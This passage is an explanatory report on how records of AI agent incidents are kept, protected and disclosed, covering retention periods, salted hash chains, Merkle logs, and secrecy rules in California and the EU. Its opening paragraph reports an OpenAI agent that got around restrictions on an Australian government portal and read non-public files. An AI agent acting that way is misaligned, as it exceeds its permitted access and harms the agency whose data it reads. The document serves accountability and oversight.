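A sound log is of little use if someone deletes it before anyone knows about the incident. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and read files that were not public. Nobody told Services Australia, the agency concerned, until 10 September, 84 days later. An agency that kept its server logs for only 30 days would have had none left from the incident to compare with OpenAI's account.

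Six months would have been enough in that case, but some intrusions stay hidden for longer. Keeping everything for years would increase the privacy risks of kernel capture. The European rules allow data-protection law to set a different period. A company could reasonably match retention to the agent's power, keeping records longer for an agent that can move money than for one that summarises public documents. It should also stop automatic deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

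A tamper-evident log can still allow deletion. If the chain contains a fingerprint of each message instead of the message itself, the company can delete the message later and the chain will still pass the check. The company should mix a long random number into each message before computing the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the message. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message, such as a phone number, and confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint. An investigator could then tell that a deleted message had existed but could not read it.

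Trade secrecy also limits access. California's law exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets when passing reports on (Counsel Stack). Even the copies sent to legislators may have parts removed for this reason, according to CalMatters (2025). The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a yearly report to the legislature on these incidents, first due on 1 January 2027.

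In Europe, the AI Office must publish its decisions against operators while taking account of confidential information. It may use information it collects in an investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act. A customer seeking compensation for a stolen token might therefore have to get the evidence some other way.

Secrecy is easier to justify for some records than for others. A model's training data may be valuable to a competitor, and an investigator could examine it on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy is harder to justify for a list of files that an agent took from a victim, because the victim owns the files and needs the list to limit the damage.

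A Merkle log could help with this kind of partial disclosure. The company could give the victim only the entries about the victim's files, with proofs that they belong to a log whose root an auditor already holds. The proofs would show that the entries were unaltered, but not that the company had handed over every relevant one. An independent investigator would need access to the whole log to check for omissions.
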